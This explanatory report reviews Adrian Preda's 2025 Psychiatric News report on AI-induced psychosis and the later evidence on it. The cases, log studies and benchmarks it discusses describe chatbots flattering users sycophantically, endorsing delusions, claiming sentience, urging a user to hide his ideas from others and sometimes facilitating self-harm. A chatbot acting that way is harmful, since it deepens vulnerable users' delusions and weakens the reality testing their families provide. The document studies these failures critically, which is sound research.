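# Adrian Preda's 2025 Psychiatric News report on AI-induced psychosis

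## What is the report, and what evidence did it have?

*AI-Induced Psychosis*, subtitled "A New Frontier in Mental Health", is a special report by the psychiatrist Adrian Preda on the risks that chatbots pose to mental health. It appeared in October 2025 in *Psychiatric News*, the newspaper of the American Psychiatric Association (volume 60, issue 10, doi 10.1176/appi.pn.2025.10.10.5). Preda argues that long, intense conversations with a personalised chatbot can push vulnerable people into psychosis, in which a person loses touch with reality. He thinks the resulting illness may deserve its own name, and provisionally calls it AI-induced psychosis (AIP).

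Preda based the report on case reports and press coverage, and wrote it for *Psychiatric News*, the American Psychiatric Association newspaper that he edits. It is not a research study or an association guideline. Preda is a professor of clinical psychiatry at the University of California, Irvine. The association's trustees appointed him editor in chief from 1 January 2024, according to the university's health system, UCI Health (2023). His earlier research at Yale was on a related subject, the early stage of schizophrenia before a full psychotic episode (American Psychiatric Association, *Adrian Preda, M.D., Named Editor in Chief of Psychiatric News*, 2023).

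The report can't be taken as the association's position, even though it appeared in the association's newspaper under the editor's name. The newspaper carries a disclaimer that its content does not necessarily reflect the association's views and that "clinical opinions are not peer reviewed and thus should be independently verified". The disclaimer appears, for example, at the foot of Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026).

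A podcast version, *AI-Induced Psychosis with Dr. Adrian Preda*, followed on 16 October 2025. Preda (2025) made it with Google NotebookLM, an AI tool that generated a conversation about the report between two synthetic hosts. Speaking in his own voice at the end of the episode, he says he needed several rounds of revision to make sure that the dialogue contained nothing invented and kept to the report's emphasis. The episode is therefore a fair guide to his argument, but it is a poor guide to his wording because the transcript is rough (it spells his surname at least six ways) and the hosts improvise sample replies from an imaginary chatbot, which are not Preda's text. Points below that rest on the podcast alone are attributed to it.

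### The terms

The main signs of psychosis are delusions, hallucinations (seeing or hearing things that are not there) and disorganised thinking. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* quotes the American diagnostic manual, DSM-5, which describes delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". For example, a man who wrongly suspects his neighbours of spying on him is simply mistaken if he asks around and drops the idea, but he may be deluded if he keeps believing it whatever he finds out.

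Reality testing means checking one's beliefs against evidence and other people's views. He did this in the first case but failed to in the second. Friends and relatives often do it for each other without noticing, by asking what someone has actually seen.

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user, whether or not the user is right. In the psychiatric journal paper *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) trace it to training methods that reward user satisfaction. An AI companion is a chatbot personalised to act as a friend or partner, usually with a memory of past conversations.

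Preda's term, "AI-induced psychosis", means that the chatbot caused the illness, so other psychiatrists avoid it. Sarma, who helped document one of the first clinical cases at the University of California, San Francisco, explains in UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* that the team writes "AI-associated psychosis" because nobody yet knows how the psychosis and the chatbot use are related. That term covers any psychosis that begins or worsens during intensive chatbot use, and it suits the cases known in 2025 better. Neither term is an official diagnosis, and neither is the looser "AI psychosis", as the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?* notes.

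### The cases behind it

Two years before Preda's report, in August 2023, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard published an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that asked whether chatbots might trigger delusions in people prone to psychosis. According to Dolan's summary in *ChatGPT psychosis?* (2025), Østergaard reasoned that a conversation with a chatbot feels like a conversation with someone alive, even though the user knows it is a machine. He thought this tension could trigger delusions in a predisposed person, especially when the replies confirmed far-fetched ideas. He had no verified cases, and his examples were imaginary, such as a user who believes that a foreign intelligence agency is spying on him through the chatbot.

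By August 2025, users, relatives and journalists had written to Østergaard about very long chat sessions in which odd ideas became convictions. Monthly views of his old editorial had risen from about 100 to more than 1,300 between May and June, at a time of heavy press coverage and shortly after an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model that critics found overly sycophantic. Neither the messages nor the views measure illness, because page views track attention and people who write to the author of a warning have usually already recognised themselves or a relative in it. In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, Østergaard said he was "quite certain" that the link is causal, but called his own opinion "quite uninteresting" until someone had tested it.

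Preda's evidence of harm came largely from newspapers. He cites three press stories from 2025, by Taylor, by Jargon, and by Jargon and Kessler, to support a sentence about psychosis, suicidality and murder-suicide. The murder-suicide is very likely the one that the Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025, since both the date and the subject fit. In that case, a 56-year-old man with a history of mental illness talked with ChatGPT at length, named it "Bobby", and came to believe that people around him were conspiring against him. He killed his mother and himself.

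The newspaper reported the man's earlier illness, the long conversations and replies that endorsed his suspicions. It is reasonable to infer that those replies made his delusions worse, but this remains an inference, and Aarhus University qualifies it with "appears". Nothing in the reporting could establish that he would not have killed without them. Ten months later, Olisaeloka and colleagues still used "allegedly" when describing the killing itself.

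A New York Times story from the same year, which Dolan retells, ended less badly. A Manhattan accountant had asked ChatGPT about simulation theory, the idea that reality is a computer simulation. The replies allegedly described him as a soul placed in a false world to wake it, encouraged him to give up his medication and assured him that he could fly if he believed it completely. He spent up to 16 hours a day in these conversations before he realised that something was wrong and stepped back. The case illustrates how far such an exchange can go, but only a doctor who examined him could determine whether he was ever clinically psychotic.

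Doctors had begun to see such people too. In August 2025 Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, wrote on social media that he had seen a dozen people hospitalised that year after "losing touch with reality because of AI" (Harrison Dupré, *Research Psychiatrist Warns He's Seeing a Wave of AI Psychosis*). According to Medscape's *AI Psychosis* (2025), all 12 had long sessions of hundreds of messages, and one patient's discussion of quantum mechanics started normally and turned into "something almost religious". Sakata also spoke with families, roommates and outpatient clinicians, and in several cases the symptoms seemed to intensify within a few days of sustained use. By comparison, researchers at Yale found an average of about 22 months between the first subtle changes and a full psychotic episode.

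Sakata's patients are better evidence than the press stories, because a psychiatrist examined them and checked their accounts with people who knew them. But it is hard to attribute their psychosis to AI alone. Some had recently lost a job, some had used alcohol or stimulants, and some had an underlying mood disorder. Poor sleep and isolation were common in the days before their symptoms worsened. Sakata called AI "the trigger" but "not the gun". The speed of onset is also hard to judge, because the Yale figure counts from the first faint signs of illness, and a family that notices a crisis only in its last week may have missed a year of slow change.

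### The benefits Preda grants

Preda's report opens with the potential benefits of chatbots, which can offer round-the-clock support to people who may otherwise be isolated or unable to get care. He cites five papers from 2024 and 2025, by Costello, Cui, Li, McBain, Meyer and their colleagues, as early signs that chatbots can lower distress, prompt self-reflection, weaken conspiracy beliefs and help to sort patients by suicide risk. The podcast adds some practical uses in supervised settings, such as mood tracking and medication reminders, and the point that some people will type things they would be too ashamed to tell a therapist face to face.

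Preda states that all of these results came from chatbots with "prespecified instructions", meaning that the researchers decided beforehand what the chatbot was for and how it should behave. The hosts of Preda's podcast single out an experiment with a chatbot set up as a "street epistemologist", someone who gently questions people about their reasons for a belief. Participants who held conspiracy beliefs held them somewhat less firmly afterward.

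This experiment shows that a chatbot can do something close to reality testing when its designers ask it to, so chatbots do not inherently have to agree endlessly with users. That does not mean such a chatbot could help a psychotic patient, because resistance to evidence is part of what makes a belief a delusion, whereas even a stubborn conspiracy belief can give way to a good question.

Later work is consistent with Preda's five papers. A team at Dartmouth ran what *AI Psychosis* describes as the first clinical trial of a therapy chatbot built on generative AI. The team found that symptoms of depression and anxiety, and the risk of eating disorders, fell more among users than in a control group. But the control group received no treatment, so the trial cannot separate the effect of this chatbot from the effect of getting any regular attention.

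According to the podcast's account of the report, trouble began when people moved from such bounded tools to open-ended companions, which learn about the user, remember earlier conversations and chat like a friend about anything. Nobody has given these companions a therapeutic task, and no researcher limits the exchange. Preda thinks the new element is the relationship itself. People with psychosis have long believed that their televisions were speaking to them, but televisions do not reply. He told the Wall Street Journal, in *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Say Doctors*, that chatbots "simulate human relationships" and that nothing before them had done so.

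The contrast is sensible, but it has two weak points. First, the best-known cases do not involve dedicated companion apps. The man in Connecticut and the accountant in Manhattan both used ChatGPT, a general assistant, so "companion" has to mean a way of using a chatbot more than a type of product. Second, the evidence of benefits comes from controlled studies of ordinary participants, while the evidence of harms comes from individual disasters. Nobody had compared how often similar users became ill with bounded and open-ended chatbots. The podcast's hosts themselves say that the vast majority of users report neutral or even positive experiences.

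### What such cases can and cannot show

Preda concedes the main limitation in his opening paragraphs. He writes that in October 2025 there were individual cases and media coverage but "no epidemiological studies." Nobody had measured how many chatbot users in a defined population develop psychosis, or whether they do so more often than other people. According to the podcast, he stresses this repeatedly. He bases his case for acting anyway on how severe the harm was in the few known cases, not on evidence that they are common.

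A single well-documented case is enough to prove that a person can become delusional during long chatbot conversations in which the chatbot endorses the delusion. A dozen cases can give a first idea of what the condition looks like and what a doctor should ask about. Preda's illustrative patient, "Brandon", can't serve as evidence for either purpose because he is a composite of several real tragedies. Chat logs are especially useful in case reports because they preserve the order of events better than memory does.

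The report's evidence cannot show how often chatbots induce psychosis. *AI Psychosis* puts ChatGPT's audience in November 2025 at more than 800 million people a week. In a group that large, many people will become psychotic each year for reasons unrelated to software, and some of them will have been heavy users. We would therefore expect a handful of striking stories whether or not chatbots did harm. Newspapers also print the worst cases, and Østergaard considers the two fatal ones he discusses to be probably the most extreme on record. The first counts from hospital records did not come until 2026.

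Cause is even harder to establish, and Sarma calls it a "chicken and egg" problem. Someone developing psychosis may sleep badly, withdraw from friends and become absorbed in a private idea, and may well end up talking to a chatbot at night. Relatives who later find the logs will notice the chatbot before the illness. John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, told Time that he did not think a chatbot was likely to induce psychosis in someone with no other risk factors. But he added that people may not know they have such risk factors. A clean psychiatric record, which many press stories emphasise, is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that someone was not already at risk.

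None of this rules out harm from chatbots. What a patient reads in a chatbot's replies can worsen an illness that started on its own, and a doctor would want to know if it had. Østergaard proposed investigating this through case reports by clinicians who have examined the patient, interviews with people who have had these experiences, and experiments that measure volunteers' thoughts and mood as they talk with a chatbot. Hardly any of that work existed when Preda's report went to press.

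## How could a chatbot strengthen a delusion, and has the explanation been tested?

Preda explains the danger through Brandon, a composite patient whose story the podcast tells at length. Brandon is 42 and has become isolated, perhaps after a breakup or the loss of a job. He downloads a companion app, names the chatbot Paul, switches on its memory and talks to it for hours a day, often late into the night. Soon he is telling Paul that his neighbours may be watching him and that someone may be tampering with his food. Paul responds with sympathy and often endorses his suspicions, rather than helping him test them against reality. Brandon withdraws from people who might question him and collects evidence that only Paul accepts. By the end he believes that Paul is a living consciousness trapped in the computer and that only he can communicate with it.

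The story is a composite, so it illustrates how the steps would fit together but is not evidence that they do. The podcast calls Preda's explanation a "delusion accelerator loop" with four parts: mirroring, sycophancy, persistent memory and a vulnerable user.

### The four parts of the loop

Mirroring means matching the user's emotional tone. When Brandon writes that he is frightened, the chatbot dwells on how frightening his situation must be. Therapists also do this, for good reason, but a therapist would then ask about the evidence. Preda objects that the chatbot stops at sympathy, which Brandon can easily take as agreement that there is something to fear.

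A sycophantic chatbot agrees with the suspicion itself. Preda attributes this to the way developers train chatbots on user approval. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large amount of writing. Developers then have it produce several replies to the same message and ask people which they prefer. A second program learns from these choices to predict which replies people will like, and the developers adjust the chatbot until its replies score well with that program. Only the raters judge whether a reply is true. They can mark down a wrong date, but nobody rating a reply to Brandon could know whether his neighbours were watching him.

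Raters also have ordinary human weaknesses. Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025), in *The Psychogenic Machine*, point out that people tend to prefer replies that match their beliefs and to put comfort ahead of accuracy. If raters pick the agreeable reply even slightly more often than an equally good critical one, training can turn that preference into a general habit. According to the podcast, developers also reward whatever keeps users chatting, though raters' approval alone would produce the agreement.

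Persistent memory then carries the suspicion into later conversations. In the podcast's example, Brandon mentions on Monday that a colleague may be sabotaging his work, and the app stores this. When he returns on Wednesday, the chatbot treats the sabotage as an established fact. Each conversation builds on the last, and Brandon never has to justify his suspicion again.

The last part of the explanation is the user's vulnerability. The podcast lists people prone to psychosis (for example, through family history), autistic people who rely heavily on digital contact, isolated people and people already in a crisis. Preda therefore expects the same replies to have little effect on most users but do a few great harm.

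### Agreement that looks like evidence

An example with invented numbers illustrates why constant agreement matters. Suppose Brandon thinks there is a 10% chance that his neighbours are spying on him, which is odds of 1 to 9. He assumes that Paul would be twice as likely to agree if the spying were real as if it were not, so each agreeing reply doubles the odds. His belief rises to 18% after one reply, then to 31%, 47% and 64%. After five replies the odds are 32 to 9, or about 78%.

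But Paul has no information about the neighbours. If it would agree whether or not they were spying, its agreement isn't evidence either way. Each reply multiplies the odds by 1, so Brandon's estimate should stay at 10% however many replies he gets. His arithmetic is correct, but he mistakenly treats the chatbot as if it knew what the neighbours were doing.

This might suggest that users only need to know that chatbots flatter them. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, examined that idea with a formal model in February 2026. Their simulated user starts undecided, at 50%, on a question with two possible answers and talks with a chatbot for 100 rounds. In each round:

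1. The user states an opinion, and states the answer they find likelier more often.
2. The chatbot draws two pieces of evidence, each of which points toward the truth 60% of the time.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. An impartial chatbot picks at random and reports honestly. A sycophantic one reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion the user has just stated, even if that means making it up.
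4. The user updates the belief by Bayes' rule, the same rule for weighing evidence as in the calculation above.

The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy and counted a "catastrophic" spiral whenever the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened significantly more often when just 10% of replies were sycophantic. When every reply was sycophantic, it happened in half of the conversations. Chance tips the user toward one answer, the chatbot supports it, and the user then states that answer more often and gets more support, even though the simulated chatbot has no aim of deceiving anyone. A chatbot that made up evidence at random did less damage than a sycophantic one, so the agreement mattered as well as the falsehoods. Even a chatbot restricted to true statements could mislead users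 by selecting the ones that supported their views.

Users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic did much better but weren't immune, because they had to work out from its replies how sycophantic it was. When it flattered them most of the time, they noticed and stopped trusting it. When 10% to 50% of its replies were sycophantic, they still spiralled more often than with an impartial chatbot, because a source that is sometimes informative is hard to ignore. For these informed users, a chatbot that told only selected truths was more dangerous than one that invented things, probably because selection is harder to detect. Chandra and colleagues also mention two real users who came to suspect flattery but kept spiralling. One was the Manhattan accountant, and the other believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery.

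The model shows that Preda's loop is coherent and doesn't require a foolish user. However, few people start out thinking there is a 50% chance that their neighbours are spying on them, and simulated users who started closer to the truth spiralled less. More importantly, the simulated user isn't psychotic. It is an ideal reasoner, so even if it were 99% sure of something false, enough good evidence would change its mind, whereas a delusion survives such evidence. The model therefore explains how someone could arrive at a false conviction, but not why evidence would then stop changing their mind.

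### Logs from people who came to harm

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the chat logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbot use, many of them through a support group. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, and 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o. The team defined 28 labels for things that users and chatbots did, and had an AI model apply them to every message. On a sample of 560 messages, the model's labels matched the label most human reviewers chose 78% of the time.

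More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. In about 37% the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas, and in 21% it presented itself as sentient. Brandon's final belief is typical, since all 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point, and in 18 of the 19 logs the chatbot encouraged this by claiming feelings or sentience. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it too within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations went on more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side, although chatbot companies often say that they do not optimise for time spent.

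These figures fit Preda's account of mirroring and sycophancy, but they can't confirm that either one caused the harm. The sycophancy count includes messages that only summarised what the user had said, as a good listener does, and these made up 36% of all chatbot messages. There was no comparison group, so we don't know whether chatbots flattered these 19 people more than other users. A person who is already deluded will also give a chatbot more delusions to agree with. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), a paper on whether the condition deserves its own diagnosis, still treats a causal link as unproven.

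*AI Psychosis* reports a more direct test, which adjusted an AI's replies according to a running score of the user's delusional language. That language then escalated substantially less. This suggests that the replies help drive the escalation, although a change in language doesn't necessarily mean a change in illness.

### Do chatbots ever push back?

According to the podcast, Preda cites a review in which clinicians read the logs from some severe cases and found that the chatbots made no attempt to challenge delusions or assess the risk of suicide or violence. That may well be true of those logs, but chatbots have made such attempts in other conversations, including with some people who came to harm.

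In the 19 users' logs, Moore and colleagues found 69 messages that expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. Users also wrote 82 messages about violence toward others, and the chatbot discouraged violence in only 16.7% of those cases. The study doesn't show how often the chatbots challenged delusions, because none of its 28 labels covers that.

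Au Yeung's team measured something closer to it in September 2025, a month before Preda's report, with a test called psychosis-bench. A doctor wrote 16 conversations of 12 turns each, which progress from loneliness or curiosity to a delusion and then to a dangerous plan. The team ran them on eight models and had another model grade the replies. The models suggested professional or social help in 37% of the turns where the test checked for it, and in about 40% of the conversations they never suggested it.

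Such a suggestion is not the same as a challenge to the delusion, so Au Yeung and colleagues scored that separately, from 0 for a reply that challenges the delusion to 2 for one that endorses or embroiders it. The average was 0.91, close to the score for a reply that simply carries on with the conversation. The differences between models were large:

| Model | Suggestions of help per conversation (maximum 6) | Delusion score (0 is best, 2 is worst) | Conversations with no suggestion of help |
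|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.56 | 0.26 | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 3.75 | 0.42 | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 1.75 | 1.08 | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.69 | 1.34 | 69% |

The models offered help nearly twice as often when the scripted user stated delusions and intentions openly as when the user hinted at them. GPT-4o, which produced most of the messages in the 19 users' logs, offered no help in half of its test conversations. A lack of pushback in a log may therefore reflect which model the person used and how openly they wrote as much as how chatbots behave in general.

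Psychosis-bench reached the models through an API, the connection programmers use, whereas people in distress use an app or a website. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues compared the two in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, published in April 2026. They ran their tests in early October 2025, just as Preda's report came out. An AI model played the user in 56 conversations of 20 turns each, and for half of them research assistants pasted its messages into the ChatGPT website by hand. On the website, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5, weighted by severity. But GPT-5 still flattered the user nearly once per turn, more often than it pushed back.

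On the website, GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often, but GPT-4o did so mostly near the start of a conversation and GPT-5 mostly near the end, which is better timing if a delusion is growing. Kirgis and colleagues also found that GPT-4o behaved almost twice as badly through the API as on the website, so its psychosis-bench results may be somewhat worse than its behaviour on the website. Results can also go out of date quickly. In August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much negative behaviour as positive through the API, but by October the ratio had reversed.

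*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, August 2026) covers the newest models tested, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers took 589 stretches of real conversation from 18 users who had reported harm, and had other models write their own replies. GPT-4o showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient, in 50.3% of its replies, while GPT-5.4 did so in 15.6%. GPT-5.4 also discouraged harm 63.2% of the time, compared with 25.0% in the original conversations, although the researchers had selected those conversations because they went badly.

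Progress has been uneven, however. The older GPT-4 Turbo had a lower rate of delusional behaviour than GPT-4o, at 32.3%, and was about as sycophantic as GPT-5.4. Larger models did not reliably do better than smaller ones from the same developer. In November 2025, Au Yeung had similarly told Clegg, in *Shoggoths, Sycophancy, Psychosis, Oh My*, that "bigger models are not necessarily less sycophantic".

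When the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the conversation history, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Short tests will miss this effect, which is a concern for someone like Brandon, who talks for hours. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) identifies only one relevant earlier study of how a growing conversation changes replies to delusions. That study covered five models and left out delusions about the AI itself.

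### Memory and vulnerability

Persistent memory differs from a long conversation because it carries selected facts into new conversations. The podcast calls memory "the engine driving the loop", but researchers have tested it less than any other part of the mechanism. Kirgis's team used temporary chats to keep one test from influencing the next, so they could not study memory, and DelusionEval did not include memory systems either. The 19 users' logs contain only indirect evidence. Some users tried to preserve "their" chatbot with rituals and coded messages, and one pasted the same text into many conversations to keep its personality. These users clearly wanted the chatbot to remember, but their attempts don't show how automatic memory affects a belief.

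The closest test, reported in *Recalling Too Well* (2026), used ordinary misconceptions. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues generated conversations in which a user voices a misconception about science, medicine or morals, then asked the model the underlying question. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 abandoned a correct answer for the user's wrong one 5.7% of the time when it had the whole earlier conversation, and 41.2% of the time when it had only the notes saved by a memory system called Mem0. On science and medicine the increase was much smaller, from 1.1% to 3.5%. The memory systems tended to save the user's claim and drop the correction that followed.

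This closely resembles what Preda describes, a suspicion that returns as a fact. It also suggests that pushback alone might not have protected Brandon. With Mem0, the error rate on moral questions was 42.1% when the chatbot had criticised the misconception, and 43.7% when it had supported it. The rate fell to 6.9% only when the user had also admitted the mistake, which a deluded user is unlikely to do.

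Still, Bensal and colleagues used artificial conversations without delusions, and they tested memory products sold to developers, not the memory built into a companion app. Two other tests, *PersistBench* (2026) and *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), measure the same general failure, which both call memory-induced sycophancy. Memory can make a chatbot defer to a user's mistake, but none of these studies shows that memory makes a delusion worse. Preda's proposal to restrict what chatbots remember is a reasonable precaution, but it lacks direct evidence.

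The studies provide even less evidence about which users are vulnerable. Simulated users have no family history of psychosis to examine, and only four of the 19 people in the log study gave any demographic details. The formal model suggests that a user can become convinced of something false without any special vulnerability, but it does not cover illness. Finding out who becomes psychotic requires medical histories, which are available in hospital records but missing from most chat logs.

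## Is AI-induced psychosis a new illness, and how common is it?

Preda proposes AI-induced psychosis as a distinct syndrome, a set of symptoms that tend to occur together. According to his podcast, a doctor should consider it only if intense chatbot use clearly came before the symptoms. The symptoms may develop within a few days of almost uninterrupted use, or over weeks or a few months. He tentatively suggests that it develops fastest in people who chat for long stretches without sleep.

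### The proposed syndrome

The podcast describes delusions that may be paranoid, grandiose or referential (finding private messages in ordinary events). Many patients believe the chatbot is a real person, a trapped soul or a higher power, but Preda doesn't require this belief for the diagnosis. Their mood resembles mania, with elation, irritability and angry outbursts, and some swing quickly from elation to despair and suicidal thoughts. They may barely sleep for several nights, eat little, become restless and impulsive, and fail to recognise that they are ill.

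Preda compares this picture with monomania, a pathological preoccupation with a single idea, which the French psychiatrist Jean-Étienne-Dominique Esquirol described in 1819. Esquirol placed it between mania and depression. The patient's thoughts stayed fixed on one subject, as in depression, but the patient was also exalted about it and busy pursuing it, as in mania. In AIP the subject is the chatbot, and patients are absorbed in keeping the conversation going, in following what they take to be its instructions, and in the story it has helped them build.

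The comparison is meant to separate AIP from psychotic mania, which typically involves flight of ideas, where thoughts race from one topic to the next and attention scatters, whereas in AIP attention stays fixed. This distinction matters because nearly everything else in Preda's description, including elation and lost sleep, also occurs in mania. But he weakens it by including patients who wander off the point or whose thinking is plainly disorganised.

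### How well do real patients match it?

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional, "Ms. A", who understood how language models work. She took a stimulant for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder and an antidepressant. After losing sleep while on call, she asked GPT-4o whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. The chatbot warned her that it could never replace him. But over another sleepless night it also listed traces he had left online, told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging, and assured her she wasn't crazy. Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced she could communicate with him.

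The lost sleep, rapid onset and single preoccupation all fit Preda's description. However, Ms. A arrived with pressured speech (fast and hard to interrupt) and flight of ideas, which is supposed to distinguish mania from AIP. Pierre's team thought she had either a brief psychotic disorder or manic psychosis. Preda could fairly reply that her delusion stayed on one subject even while her speech jumped around, but then a doctor can't rule out AIP just because a patient's thoughts are racing.

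In August 2026 Østergaard and a colleague described a Danish student in his twenties with no known personal or family history of mental illness. He had uploaded about 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. Over the following weeks he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement that could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting stock markets. ChatGPT encouraged the idea and urged him to keep it from people who did not understand him. He contacted several politicians and spent two days roaming the grounds of the Danish parliament before his family took him to hospital.

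His delusions were grandiose and referential, and they formed one story, as Preda would expect. But his smartwatch generally recorded about eight hours of sleep a night, his thoughts raced, and he was easily distracted. His doctors settled on an existing diagnosis, a single manic episode with psychotic symptoms. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (2026) describes a third patient, who became manic after taking drugs. The doctors did not consider the chatbot the main cause.

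Three cases are too few to show what a typical patient looks like, especially as journals favour unusual cases. Still, two of these patients were manic and the third may have been, so the cases offer little support for separating AI-induced psychosis from mania.

A broader comparison fits Preda's account better. In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues compare the symptoms described in press and medical reports with the definitions in DSM-5-TR and ICD-11, the current American and international diagnostic manuals. Delusions dominate these reports and hallucinations are rare. The patients act aimlessly less often than people with classic disorganised psychosis, because they organise their behaviour around the chatbot and neglect sleep, work and relationships. They also hand decisions to the chatbot willingly, whereas some people with psychosis feel that an outside force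 controls them against their will. This somewhat resembles monomania, but the comparison relies heavily on press stories, and some of the patterns reflect the team's own ideas about what was happening.

### What hospital records show

Torous, the Boston psychiatrist who doubted that a chatbot could induce psychosis in someone with no other risk factors, specialises in treating the condition. In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?*, he said that the news coverage had led him to expect a wave of patients, but that the wave never came. He thinks people apply the label whenever AI is involved at all. He and two colleagues therefore distinguished four roles that a chatbot can play:

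- A catalyst triggers psychotic symptoms in someone with no history of psychotic illness.
- An amplifier worsens symptoms in someone who already had them.
- A co-author develops a story with the user over time and encourages risky action. Torous's example is a British teenager who broke into Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the Queen, after a chatbot had reinforced his claim to be an assassin.
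- An object is what the delusion is about, for instance when a patient believes that the chatbot has supernatural powers.

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, applied these roles to patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They searched mental health notes from December 2022 to mid-April 2026 for words related to AI, kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, and read the notes to discard accidental matches. Of 215,712 patients, 73 remained. In 28, or 0.013% of the original group, chatbot use appeared to have worsened the psychosis. Another 28 had delusions involving AI but no recorded chatbot use, and 17 had used AI harmlessly, for example to find recipes.

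Seventeen of the 28 patients with AI psychosis (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 29% of those with AI-themed delusions but no recorded use and 18% of the harmless users. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages are "hungry for answers" about what they are starting to experience. A chatbot that readily supplies answers could be especially harmful then. But the difference may also arise because doctors question new patients more thoroughly, or are quicker to blame a chatbot when there is no earlier psychosis to explain the symptoms. Age probably doesn't explain the gap between the patients with AI psychosis and the harmless users, since their median ages were 27.5 and 29.

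Patients in a first psychotic episode may have been unwell before it. Of the 28 patients, 25 had a history of psychiatric medication, so at least 14 of the 17 in a first episode had one. The raters classed the chatbot as an amplifier in 18 cases (64%), as the object in six (21%), as a catalyst in only three (11%) and as a co-author in none. One case fitted no role.

The low number of catalysts depends on a difficult judgement about when the symptoms began. Only 11 of the 28 patients had been psychotic before, so at least seven of the 18 amplifier cases were first episodes. In those cases, the raters decided that symptoms were already emerging when the chatbot made them worse. They relied only on the doctors' notes, and a doctor who first meets a patient after weeks of intensive chatting may not know whether the symptoms or the chatting started first.

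The study gives little support for a single syndrome. The 28 patients had seven different primary diagnoses, most often unspecified psychosis (eight), schizophrenia (seven) and bipolar disorder with psychotic features (seven). The raters also classified the chatbot as the object of the delusion in only six patients, though we might expect it to be the object in most if AIP were a monomania about chatbots. This second point is weaker because the raters assigned the chatbot only one role per patient, and a chatbot that amplifies a delusion can also be its object.

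Doctors documented 24 of the 28 cases after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The timing fits the theory that sycophancy causes the harm but can't confirm it, because more than half of the study period came after the release, chatbot use was growing, and by 2025 doctors were hearing about AI psychosis in the news. Doctors also named ChatGPT in their notes in only 15 of the cases.

An earlier version of *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* called AI psychosis "an infrequent but real phenomenon". That description is justified if it means that doctors see patients whose psychosis seems to worsen with chatbot use. The number of such patients outside the hospital is much less certain.

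### How common is it?

Bergson's team calculated the 0.013% figure by dividing the number of cases by the number of people who received mental health care at one medical centre, whether or not they had ever used a chatbot. It is therefore neither the rate in the general population nor the risk that a chatbot user will become psychotic. Only patients with a psychotic disorder could count as cases, so the proportion among those patients must be higher. If one patient in 20 had such a disorder, for example, that proportion would be about 0.26%.

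A records search also misses patients who didn't seek care at that hospital, didn't mention the chatbot, or had a doctor who didn't record it in words that the search covered. The Danish man's case shows how easily a chatbot's role can be overlooked. He told emergency staff that some of his ideas had developed in conversations with ChatGPT, but nobody asked further. About six months after leaving hospital, he read a newspaper article about chatbots and delusions and contacted the journalist. His psychiatrist read the chat log only after that, and realised how large a part ChatGPT had played.

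Torous's report of few or no cases in his clinic is compatible with the Vanderbilt count. Twenty-eight patients in 40 months is fewer than one a month at a large medical centre, so a psychiatrist elsewhere could easily see none, or see one without recognising the chatbot's role.

Three other counts are available. Østergaard's team searched Danish psychiatric records for mentions of chatbots (Aarhus University, *New research*, 2026). Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues analysed reports that users and people close to them had sent to a support group, the Human Line Project (*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, 2026). OpenAI estimated how many of its own users show signs of psychosis or mania (*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025).

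| Source | What it counts | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergson and colleagues | Patients whose psychosis chatbot use appeared to worsen | 215,712 mental health patients at one US centre | 28 (0.013%) |
| Aarhus University | Patients whose mental health chatbot use appeared to harm in any way | 53,974 psychiatric patients in one Danish region | 38 (0.07%) |
| Morrin and colleagues | Reports that describe delusions | 185 reports of harm | 102 (55%) |
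| OpenAI | Users with possible signs of a psychotic or manic emergency | All ChatGPT users active in a given week | 0.07% |

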